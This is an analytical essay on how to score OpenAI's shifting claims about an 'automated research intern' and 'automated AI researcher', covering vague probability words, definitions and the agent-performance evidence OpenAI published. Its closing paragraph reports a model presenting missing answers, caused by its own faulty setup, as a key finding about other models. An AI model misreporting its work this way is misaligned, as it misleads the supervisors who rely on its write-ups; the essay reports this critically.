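# Scoring vague and shifting milestones in claims about automated AI research

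## The claims, and what it takes to score one

Several AI companies have said that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and some have given dates. OpenAI has been the most specific. Its targets have included an "automated alignment researcher", an "automated research intern" and an "automated AI researcher", and in September 2026 it announced that it had its intern. None of these names has a settled meaning, and the targets changed between 2023 and 2026. To judge whether OpenAI was right, we first have to work out what it said would happen and how sure it was. We then have to decide whether a later change of target was an honest update or goalpost-moving, which means changing the test to protect a claim from the evidence while presenting the result as a verdict on the original claim.

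The systems in question are AI agents, programs that use a language model to break a task into steps, write and run code, check the results and continue with little human help. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It gets harder with superintelligence, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described in an OpenAI livestream (2025) as systems smarter than all of us "on a large number of critical axes". According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), this is because current alignment methods depend on human supervision, and people will not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are.

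Developers want AI to do research partly because so much research is routine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and agents can now often handle tasks of that length. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he expects this to be enough for AI to advance its own development even without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper and could help with alignment, since an automated researcher can also work on safety.

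That last hope is older than the current targets. In July 2023 Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, described the plan in AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. To make the first automated researcher trustworthy, someone has to align it, and until then its work on aligning others isn't worth much. Small faults can also build up. Clark calculates that a technique that is 99.9 percent accurate falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations of AI systems building their successors, and to about 61 percent after 500.

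OpenAI is not alone in this. Anthropic has published work on automated alignment researchers, Google DeepMind says that developers should automate alignment research "when feasible", and at least two startups exist for the purpose of automating AI research. But OpenAI put dates on its targets, and four of them matter most here:

- July 2023: OpenAI sets itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment, by way of an automated alignment researcher.
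- October 2025: OpenAI announces targets for a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- September 2026: OpenAI says that it has met the intern goal "according to our measurements".
- March 2028: the target date for the automated AI researcher, still ahead as of December 2026.

### An event, a date, a probability and a judge

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what the forecaster predicted, by when, how likely they thought it was, and who decides whether it happened.

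Most of the trouble starts with the event. A milestone is a named state of affairs that a claim says will be reached, and the name alone is rarely enough to score the claim. "Research intern" could mean a system that runs an experiment someone else designed, or one that a laboratory would rather have than a human intern. Each exact meaning that the words allow is a reading, and the same system can pass on one reading and fail on another. A resolution criterion fixes the reading in advance by stating the test by which someone will judge the forecast true or false. OpenAI described its intern in October 2025, then defined it in different words in September 2026, on the day it said it had succeeded.

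Dates cause less trouble, but they can still be ambiguous. "By September" could mean before the month begins or before it ends. The difference hardly matters for the intern, because OpenAI made its announcement on September 6, only days into the month. It would have mattered much more to someone who had bet on a result that arrived on September 20.

The stated probability determines how much the outcome should count for or against the forecaster. Someone who gives events a 60 percent chance expects four in ten not to happen, so one failure is weak evidence of bad judgment. It is much stronger evidence if the forecaster said 99 percent. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, account for this, but they can only be applied to a numerical probability.

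The judge applies the criterion once the date arrives. The 2023 announcement named one in a footnote, where OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that someone has solved it. That community is large, often disagrees and has no procedure for reaching a verdict, but it is at least outside the company. For the intern, OpenAI set the goal, took the measurements and announced the result.

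Clark's own forecast comes close to meeting all four requirements. In May 2026 Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at "60%+" by the end of 2028. That gives a date and a number, and Clark also does not expect it to happen in 2026, which readers can check early. But "60%+" is a floor, so it covers both someone who is barely persuaded and someone who is nearly certain. Clark also defines the event as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so no successor has to exist. In January 2029 careful readers could disagree about whether the best available system meets that definition, and Clark named nobody to decide.

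### Forecasts, goals, promises and conditional plans

OpenAI's statements are harder to score than Clark's, mainly because many of them are not forecasts. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos warn in their standard forecasting textbook that businesses often confuse forecasts with goals and plans. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines a forecast as a prediction of the future that is as accurate as possible given all the available information, a goal as what you would like to happen, and planning as working out the actions needed to make forecasts and goals match.

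A forecaster may not want the forecast to come true. Clark calls the 60 percent figure a "reluctant view" and doubts that society is ready for what would follow. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki, whose company has made the automated researcher a target, published a post in September 2026 calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules.

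Forecasts and goals should be criticized differently. A forecast is bad if it gave high odds to things that did not happen, or low odds to things that did. A goal can be unrealistic, lack a plan, or be the wrong thing to aim at, and people can fairly say that its owner fell short. But a missed goal is a false forecast only if its owner also implied a probability of reaching it. For example, a runner who aims for a three-hour marathon and finishes in 3:10 has not made a false prediction.

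Promises and conditional plans concern the speaker's own conduct. In 2023 OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to superintelligence alignment. This was a promise about resources, so whether the company kept it didn't depend on whether the research succeeded. The fault to look for in these claims is that the speaker didn't do what it said it would.

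A conditional plan says what the speaker will do if something happens. During the October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would cancel its video app Sora if it turned out to be "super addictive and not about creation". In a more serious example, the September 2026 post says that whenever OpenAI finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, which may include slowing or stopping development. A conditional plan can be scored only once its condition comes true, by checking whether the speaker did what they said they would. OpenAI says that it acted on the September commitment in the summer of 2026, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. But the company decides what counts as "unacceptable", so outsiders may never learn that the condition came true.

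### One announcement, several kinds of statement

The October 2025 announcement mixed nearly all of these. On the livestream, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, which sounds like a tentative forecast. Answering questions later, he spoke of "our goal" for March 2028. A recap on X called both targets "internal goals" and, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported, included the line "We may totally fail at this goal". Pachocki said that the dates might be "quite wrong" but that the company was organizing its work around them, which makes them part of a plan. The event also covered about $1.4 trillion in financial obligations for computing infrastructure, which are commitments to other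 companies.

If September 2026 had passed with no intern, OpenAI would have missed a goal that it had openly said it might miss. Critics could have called the goal unrealistic, but the word "plausible" would not have justified calling it a failed prediction. People less often notice that a company that says it may totally fail also doesn't earn much credit as a forecaster when it succeeds, however impressive the engineering.

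One remark on the livestream does imply a probability. Altman, explaining why OpenAI would need still more computing power, spoke of Pachocki's research program coming to fruition, "which we think it will". That puts the odds above even. But the remark has no date and may refer to the whole program, so it doesn't establish the same odds for the September 2026 milestone.

OpenAI's goal is some evidence of the odds it gives itself, since nobody announces a goal they give a one percent chance, least of all while arranging infrastructure on that scale. But how strong that evidence is depends on how the company sets goals. Some organizations set targets they expect to hit nine times in ten, and others set targets they expect to miss more often than not, because ambitious targets get better work out of people. Altman told viewers that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Without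 a record of those earlier goals, an outsider can't turn a new one into a percentage.

Much of this was lost in the press. The Information described the targets as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. TechCrunch's headline was unqualified, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025), but the article described OpenAI only as "tracking toward" its targets, so readers who later mark OpenAI right or wrong on "will have" are scoring the headline.

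### Why "plausible" has no number

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in March 1951, when a US National Intelligence Estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for these estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

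Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed to fix this by tying a handful of phrases to numbers. "Probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" 93 percent, give or take 6. "Possible" would have no number. Analysts would reserve it, without adjectives, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Kent listed "conceivable", "may" and "might" among its synonyms. "Plausible" is not on the list, though it seems similar in meaning.

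Altman's full phrase was "we think it is plausible", and Kent also discussed phrases of this kind. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" should literally mean about 56 percent, which writers hardly ever intend. Kent wanted "we think" to carry the same weight as "we believe", but "plausible" has no assigned odds, so readers can't work out a number for Altman's phrase. Kent suspected that writers often use such phrases to escape responsibility for a judgment. That may be unfair to Altman, who volunteered the chance of failure, and Kent accepted that the odds can't be estimated for some questions.

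Kent's scheme never caught on, and later surveys have found the same confusion among the general public. Collins's *How likely is “likely”?* summarizes a survey of 1,700 people in which the middle 90 percent of answers for "real possibility" ran from 20 to 80 percent, the same spread Kent had found on the board. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that, in a quiz with more than 5,000 participants, answers for "realistic possibility" varied more than those for any other phrase tested. British officials define that phrase as a 40 to 50 percent chance.

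Specialists also use "plausible" precisely to keep probability out of the discussion. The US Supreme Court requires a lawsuit to make a plausible claim, and held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* that this is "not akin to a 'probability requirement'", only something more than "sheer possibility" (FindLaw, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary*). Scenario planners, who help organizations imagine different futures, ask for plausible outcomes so that people will look beyond the probable ones. The word doesn't seem to have that effect. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people to give extreme values for outcomes such as British coronavirus deaths. Some had to keep their values "probable" and others "plausible", and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. A follow-up analysis found that participants understood the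 two words in much the same way. The researchers did not ask what percentage "plausible" stands for, but their results suggest that many people who heard Altman say "plausible" took it to mean "probable".

Readers interpret a probability phrase more accurately when its numerical range is written next to it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that the writer could have meant. They then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. If the official range is 5 to 20 percent and a reader answers 1 to 15, the two share 10 points out of a combined 19, an overlap of about 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. Putting the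 ranges in a separate table or a pop-up helped much less. Even the brackets closed only half of the gap to full overlap. Clark gave a number with his claim, but Altman did not, so anyone scoring Altman's "plausible" has to choose one, and the score depends on that choice. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores well and a forecast of 20 percent scores poorly.

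## What "automated research intern" could mean

Even if Altman had said "70 percent" instead of "plausible", nobody could have scored the forecast without knowing what would count as an intern, and the word "intern" is vague. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases, which stay doubtful even to someone who has all the facts. An autocomplete tool that finishes a researcher's line of code is clearly not a research intern, while a system that could do any project a laboratory gives its summer interns, as well as they do, clearly is one. A system that finishes two-day experiments on its own about half the time, and often fails to notice when it has gone wrong, is a borderline case. Two people could agree about everything in its logs and still disagree about whether it is an intern.

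The term "automated research intern" is vague partly because it is a matter of degree. If a system that handles 24-hour tasks is an intern, it would be odd to deny that one that handles 23-hour tasks is too, and there is no obvious hour at which to stop. The bigger problem is that being an intern involves several abilities. Anyone scoring the milestone has to decide how much help the system may have, how long its tasks must be, how many kinds of work it must do, how often it must succeed and how much of this work it must do at once. A system may do well on some of these counts and badly on others, and the meaning of "intern" doesn't include a way to weigh them.

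### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, check that an event is clearly defined before they assign it a probability. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but never exercises judgment. An event passes the "clarity test" if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what you meant.

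"OpenAI has an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026" fails the clairvoyant test. Even if the clairvoyant knew every task that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents, how long each would have taken a person, and every correction that anyone typed, they would still have to ask which interns we meant. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, The Information found a constant line of young AI PhDs around OpenAI's booth, many hoping to speak to its researchers and recruiters. A research intern could be someone from that line, who might already have published original work, or a student who spends the summer cleaning data.

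A version that passes would look more like this: "Agents finished, with no further human input, more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to them in September 2026 and thought would take a skilled colleague 16 to 40 hours, in the opinion of the researcher who set each task." The clairvoyant can look all of that up, including the opinions. But the wording is too detailed for an executive to read out on a livestream. A claim can also pass the clarity test without measuring what people cared about. This one might fail to, since researchers may delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to manage.

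### Sharpening and substitution

Somebody has to make a vague claim precise before anyone can judge it, but when a company does so only after the results are in, people tend to suspect a trick, sometimes unfairly. The philosopher Kit Fine's 1975 paper "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" offers a way to tell a fair choice of meaning from an unfair one. Fine treated a vague word as one that people could make precise in many ways, only some of them admissible. An admissible choice has to preserve the clear cases, so the system that can do whatever summer interns do must still count as an automated research intern, and the autocomplete tool must not. It also has to preserve the connections between cases. Fine's example was a blob of color on the border between pink and red, which we may count as either color but not as both.

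If a definition of "automated research intern" counts one system as an intern, it must also count any system that is at least as good in every respect. A fair definition also can't make the intern harder to build than the automated AI researcher, because OpenAI presented the intern as a step toward the researcher.

Sharpening a milestone means choosing one of the readings that the original words allowed, such as deciding that an intern's tasks should last three days rather than two. Substitution means replacing the milestone with one that the original words did not describe. If OpenAI had declared success because its researchers were running more experiments than ever, that would have been substitution, since a large delivery of new chips could produce the same result without an intern.

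Fine also proposed that a vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. By this rule, "OpenAI has met its intern goal" is true only if it holds on the most demanding admissible sharpening. A company that picks the easiest one is still interpreting its goal fairly, but it has shown only that it met the goal on that sharpening.

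### What OpenAI said, and when

OpenAI described the intern in two ways from the start. On the livestream of October 28, 2025, Pachocki spoke of "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power. A few minutes later, Altman called the same target "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". Pachocki was describing an effect on OpenAI's researchers, who would get more done, while Altman was loosely describing a level of ability. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, from September 2026, omits the hedge "sort of" when quoting Altman's sentence.

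Press accounts of the roadmap Pachocki presented follow the first description. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern was meant to significantly accelerate "human scientific research", which is broader than Pachocki's "our researchers". Okonkwo, in *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, also writes that the intern would speed up researchers' work, through massive computation. Both articles attribute independent research projects only to the 2028 system.

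That day, Pachocki suggested measuring progress by how long a model's tasks would take a person. He estimated about five hours for the models of the time but gave no figure for the intern. Later, Altman said it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means" than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. That is a good argument for precise milestones, but neither of them gave a definition of the intern at the time that someone could have used to check whether OpenAI had built one.

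Altman's post on X after the livestream added that the research intern would be "automated" and "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computing. It isn't clear what the chips were for. They might run many copies of a system, each doing an intern's work, which fits Pachocki's plural "interns". Or they might run one system working on a single problem, which fits his remark that people should be willing to use entire data centers on problems that really matter.

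Pachocki added a task length in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him describing a system that could take over tasks that "would take a person a few days". The magazine's own article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), set a higher bar for independence. It described an autonomous intern that would take on specific research problems "by itself", although that phrase is Heaven's paraphrase. In the same interview, Pachocki said that AI could now do in a weekend experiments that used to take a week of coding, but that it was not good enough to "take the reins and design the whole thing".

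The following month, in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), a podcast host asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know when it had reached intern level, and what piece of work it might look at to decide. Pachocki did not name one, but distinguished the intern from the full researcher by how long OpenAI would let it work "mostly autonomously" or how specific a task people had to give it. Pachocki did not expect to be able to tell a system to "go solve alignment" that year. An intern would get narrower tasks, such as trying a particular idea for improving the models or a different way to run an evaluation. For anything bigger, people would probably still want to supervise and judge which pieces fit together.

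The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a copyedited version of the interview, changes Pachocki's "or" to "and". The "or" leaves open whether a system could go from intern to researcher by improving in only one respect, while "and" suggests that it must improve in both. The difference matters because people may later treat the sentence as a definition.

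In March Pachocki measured tasks by how long a person would need, but in April the measure was how long the AI would work without much help. An agent might take two hours to finish a task that would take a person three days, or run for three days on something that a good researcher would settle in a morning. Pachocki told the podcast that models able to work alone for "a couple days" were not far off, and a reader could easily mistake this for a restatement of the March milestone.

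OpenAI published the last wording on September 6, 2026, when it announced that it had met its goal. It defined a "research intern" as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and counted among these some jobs that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

The table sets these wordings side by side. A dash means that the speaker or writer gave nothing on that point.

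| Wording | Autonomy | Task length | Breadth | Reliability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, livestream, October 2025 | Speeds up human researchers | — | OpenAI's own research | — | "Significant amount of compute" |
| Altman, livestream, October 2025 | "Assistant" | — | AI research | "Sort of" intern-level | — |
| Altman, post on X, October 2025 | "Automated" | — | AI research | — | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
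| Pachocki, magazine interview, March 2026 | People delegate tasks to it | A few days for a person | — | — | — |
| Heaven, March 2026 | "By itself" | A few days for a person | Specific research problems | — | — |
| Pachocki, podcast, April 2026 | "Mostly autonomously" | No figure; shorter unsupervised runs than the researcher's | Specific technical ideas | — | — |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | "Under human direction" | Includes a few days for a skilled researcher | Well-defined research tasks | — | — |

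### Did OpenAI lower the bar?

Anyone who reads only the March article and the September announcement will think that a system that solves problems by itself has become one that works under human direction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) lists three important qualifiers in the September definition: the tasks are well defined, a human is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months.

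Two of those three are old, however. Pachocki had been talking about a few days since March and about specific tasks since April. The third also goes back further than the critics allow. "By itself" was Heaven's phrase, and OpenAI should not be held to a journalist's paraphrase as if it were its own promise. In October 2025 Pachocki used the word "autonomously" for the 2028 system and described the intern as something that would help OpenAI's researchers. Altman called it an assistant. Human interns also work under direction. Kahn made a similar distinction, contrasting the intern with a 2028 researcher that could set its own research questions.

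Even "a few days" fits the original talk. Three working days are 24 hours, almost five times the five hours Pachocki gave for the models of October 2025, so someone measuring progress by task length might have called a model that reached it an intern. The September wording is stricter than the March wording in one respect, because it measures the task by a *skilled* researcher's time, and a skilled researcher gets more done in three days than most people do.

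The better evidence for a lower bar is Pachocki's phrase from April, "mostly autonomously". An agent that is given a task on Monday and left alone until Thursday works mostly autonomously. An agent that someone checks and corrects every hour does not, though both work under human direction. Between April and September, OpenAI's public description of the intern came to include systems that need a lot of help.

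The September definition also leaves out two elements that were there on the first day: scale and the effect on researchers. It sets no minimum amount of computing power, so a single working copy would satisfy it. This may matter little, because Altman's line about GPUs reads as much like a description of OpenAI's plans as a condition of success. Leaving out the effect on researchers is more serious. An agent that can complete a three-day task only if a researcher spends three days guiding it and checking its work could meet the definition, but it would be useless for what Pachocki described. OpenAI had not given up on this element, since elsewhere in the announcement it said that its findings fit the impression of many staff that such tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

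On balance, the September definition sharpens the original term. It describes something that a listener in October 2025 could reasonably have called a research intern, provided we keep the requirement that researchers gain from it. But it is among the less demanding readings that the original words allowed. Altman had also told the October audience that the September 2026 goal came with "a realistic shot at a tremendously important step forward in capability", so a listener could fairly have expected more than the least demanding system that fits the term.

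OpenAI's claims about the 2028 system make it harder to distinguish the intern from the researcher. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". In September, OpenAI said that the automated researcher, too, would work "under human supervision". If people will direct both systems, the two must differ in how much direction they need and how large a project they can deliver, which is roughly what Pachocki said in April.

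### What a more careful definition looks like

The reliability column of the table is nearly empty. OpenAI published success rates for its agents in September but did not include any rate in the definition. "Can carry out" is true of a system whether it succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten.

An amateur had done better two years earlier. In June 2024 a user of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, asked when an AI would be able to do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. The question, Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), starts from a general idea, "there is a model that I can use instead of hiring an intern", and then lists what such a model should be able to do:

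- turn a research paper into rough code that runs, bugs allowed
- try out different hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model
- draw graphs of how a model's errors fall during training
- compare two existing models or algorithms, for instance on accuracy or training speed
- avoid trivial mistakes, such as testing a model on the same data it learned from

The author also specified that the model need not invent new algorithms, handle complicated training across many machines, or rewrite code to run faster on the chips. These exclusions are at least as useful as the first list because they prevent a skeptic from objecting in 2026 that any real intern could do those things, and an enthusiast from waiting for a breakthrough before conceding that the milestone has arrived.

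The question still fails the clarity test. Its author admitted that it would resolve "somewhat subjectively", and the list gives no success rate either, although the last item rules out one kind of unreliability. But the author announced a one-month period for changing the criteria in response to feedback, so bettors knew when the meaning would settle. The author made one later clarification, in February 2025. The original text said that "all options" would resolve to yes if the event happened tomorrow, but one of the options was "Later than that/never". The author explained that this option excludes the others. This sharpening was harmless, since nobody could have meant the literal reading.

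Manifold's intern is an engineer who carries out other people's ideas. It resembles the one Pachocki described in April, which would take a researcher's idea and try it. The two differ mainly in setting. Work at OpenAI ordinarily involves complicated training across many machines, so an intern who couldn't handle that would be much less useful there than in a small university group. The market page doesn't specify a task length, and most of the items on its list might take a competent person anywhere from an hour to a week. At some point after the February 2025 clarification, bettors put the chance of reaching this version by the start of 2026, nine months before OpenAI's date, at 75 percent.

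In the summer of 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks Brown would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. The article's headline turned this into a different claim, that the model was better at AI research "than most human interns". A model could be the better choice for most tasks even if every intern beat it at the few tasks that matter most. Someone might also choose the model because it answers in minutes and is available at midnight, even if a person would eventually do the job better. Still, a choice between real alternatives is harder to reinterpret than the word "intern", and a survey asking many researchers to make that choice would be useful.

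### Three readings

The three readings below use only what OpenAI and those reporting on it had said publicly. In all three, "a few days" means two to five working days of a skilled researcher's time, or 16 to 40 hours, and the deadline is the end of September 2026, the more generous interpretation of "by September". All three also require that researchers get more done with the system than without it, as Pachocki's first description did.

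OpenAI never gave a success rate, so the threshold has to come from elsewhere. The strict and middle readings set it at more than half, because few laboratories would keep an intern who failed more often than not. Someone who expects an intern to succeed nine times in ten will find even the strict reading too lenient. The middle reading also limits human help to one tenth of the time the task would have taken, which is one of several ways to define "mostly autonomously" precisely.

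The readings are nested, so a system that meets a harder one also meets the easier ones:

- Strict: the system completes more than half of the research tasks of this length that people give it, with no human intervention after someone has set the task. It can do every part of the work, from designing an experiment to writing up the result, and OpenAI runs it on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. This combines Heaven's "by itself" with the "automated" intern of Altman's post.
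- Middle: the system completes more than half of the well-defined tasks of this length that people give it, across several kinds of research work. A person may step in, but spends less than a tenth of the time that the task would have taken without the system. This is closest to what Pachocki described in March and April 2026.
- Lenient: the system completes some well-defined tasks of this length, with as much human direction as it needs. This is the September 2026 definition at its weakest, together with the gain for researchers that Pachocki described in October 2025.

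## Whether the published evidence meets the intern milestone

OpenAI published many numbers when it said it had reached its intern milestone, but few of them show how well agents do an intern's work. Its definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so judging the claim requires knowing how often agents succeed at tasks of that length and how much help they need. Most of the numbers measure how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. Gear Live fairly described the evidence as "mostly about spending and volume".

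In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with more direct figures. The table sorts the main numbers from both reports by what they measure. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, and "unaided" means nobody stepped in after setting the task. The November column is based on EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The entry on experiments is based on a pseudonymous forum user's reading of OpenAI's charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026).

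| Kind | Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Input | Daily AI use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Input | Daily AI use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Activity | Experiments per person | Record high in August | Nearly level |
| Task success | Tasks of two to four hours | No rate in the text | 46% unaided in October, 23% in March |
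| Task success | Tasks of four to eight hours | Over half of successes needed human intervention | 35% unaided in October, 13% in March |

### Spending and activity

Running time is a poor measure of an agent's ability. A researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours overnight has used three agent-workdays, even if the agents produce nothing useful. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the 3.1 figure shows only how much running time people gave to agents, though it may sound like three additional researchers.

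The dollar figures are even harder to interpret because they value usage at the list prices that outside customers pay. A researcher who switched to a model that costs twice as much would double their own figure while doing the same work. EconoTimes reports that the median rose 62 percent between September and October, and that OpenAI named a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason.

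Code output and experiment counts are closer to research, but other things affect them too. In September OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It also reported that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. By November, according to Grendel1209, agent use had risen about 900 percent since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly stopped rising. This doesn't show that the agents are bad interns, because the bottleneck may now be chips. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips to run on.

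An anecdote about office hours is more telling. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold them to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting, so agents seem to have taken over work here that people used to do for each other. But most questions that someone can settle at office hours are much smaller than a three-day research task.

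### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI measured success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts tasks by outcome. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning some evidence of whether the work had succeeded, and grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months involved at least one intervention.

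The September report charts success and intervention rates by task length, but neither its text nor its captions give figures for tasks of several days, even though the definition mentions such tasks. The longest tasks discussed in the text would take a person four to eight hours. Press accounts of the November report also mention no tasks longer than eight hours.

One reason may be that OpenAI dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This is sensible, since a success rate from a dozen tasks would be mostly noise. But researchers probably delegate far fewer three-day tasks than two-hour ones, so the rule is most likely to exclude data on the longer tasks, which matter most for the milestone.

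OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 67 percent, though the real rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Research tasks are especially likely to have unclear outcomes. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, but it may take weeks to find out whether an analysis of a failed training run was right. OpenAI doesn't say in the text how many tasks it dropped for this reason.

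The task lengths are estimates too. Nobody timed a person doing the same work, and people's times vary widely. Someone who knows the code might need two hours for a job that takes a newcomer all day. The definition refers to a skilled researcher, but the note on the classifier refers only to "a human". It is also somewhat unclear whose tasks these are, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Some of the successes may therefore be software work that is ordinary at any technology company. OpenAI acknowledges that success metrics are "complex to develop and validate" and calls its measurements preliminary.

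### What the November figures add

The November report gave unaided success rates, which are much more useful for judging the intern milestone. Between March and October, agents' success rate doubled to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these rates shouldn't be treated as a continuation of the trends in the September charts.

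The rates also varied a lot by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents "fail 75%" of the second group. This is wrong because the other 75 percent includes tasks that agents completed with help, and an intern who finishes a job after asking a question hasn't failed at it.

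A larger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at. Suppose agents always succeed at 60 percent of debugging tasks and 10 percent of design tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of both in March, the overall success rate is 35 percent. If by October they delegate four debugging tasks for every design task, the rate rises to 50 percent even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warned that its own figures may reflect such changes. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also start giving them harder work, in which case the success rate understates how much the agents have improved.

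This selection effect makes the trend hard to interpret, but it matters less for the milestone. The strict and middle readings count the tasks that people give the system, so a system can pass by doing well at work that researchers picked to suit it. We can't infer from that success rate how an agent would do with all the work a human intern is given, including the tasks that researchers now keep for themselves.

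### Brown's remark and Epoch AI's test

When The Information asked Noam Brown in July about progress toward this goal, Brown expressed a preference for GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is the opinion of one OpenAI employee, but it compares the model with a human intern, which none of the figures in the table do. According to the same article, human internships were likely to be in short supply at OpenAI. If the company does hire fewer interns because agents do their work, that will be better evidence than the remark, since the company will bear the consequences if the agents turn out to be worse. But neither the remark nor a hiring cut would show whether the model can handle tasks that take several days.

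By the time of OpenAI's next major release, Pachocki had called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. Naming a specific model helps because outsiders have tested it on real work.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders judged the results against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the top score, 65 percent, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

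One failure especially relevant to an intern came when Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set those models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A human intern could easily set the limit too low, but the false finding is more worrying because a supervisor who read only the write-up might believe it.

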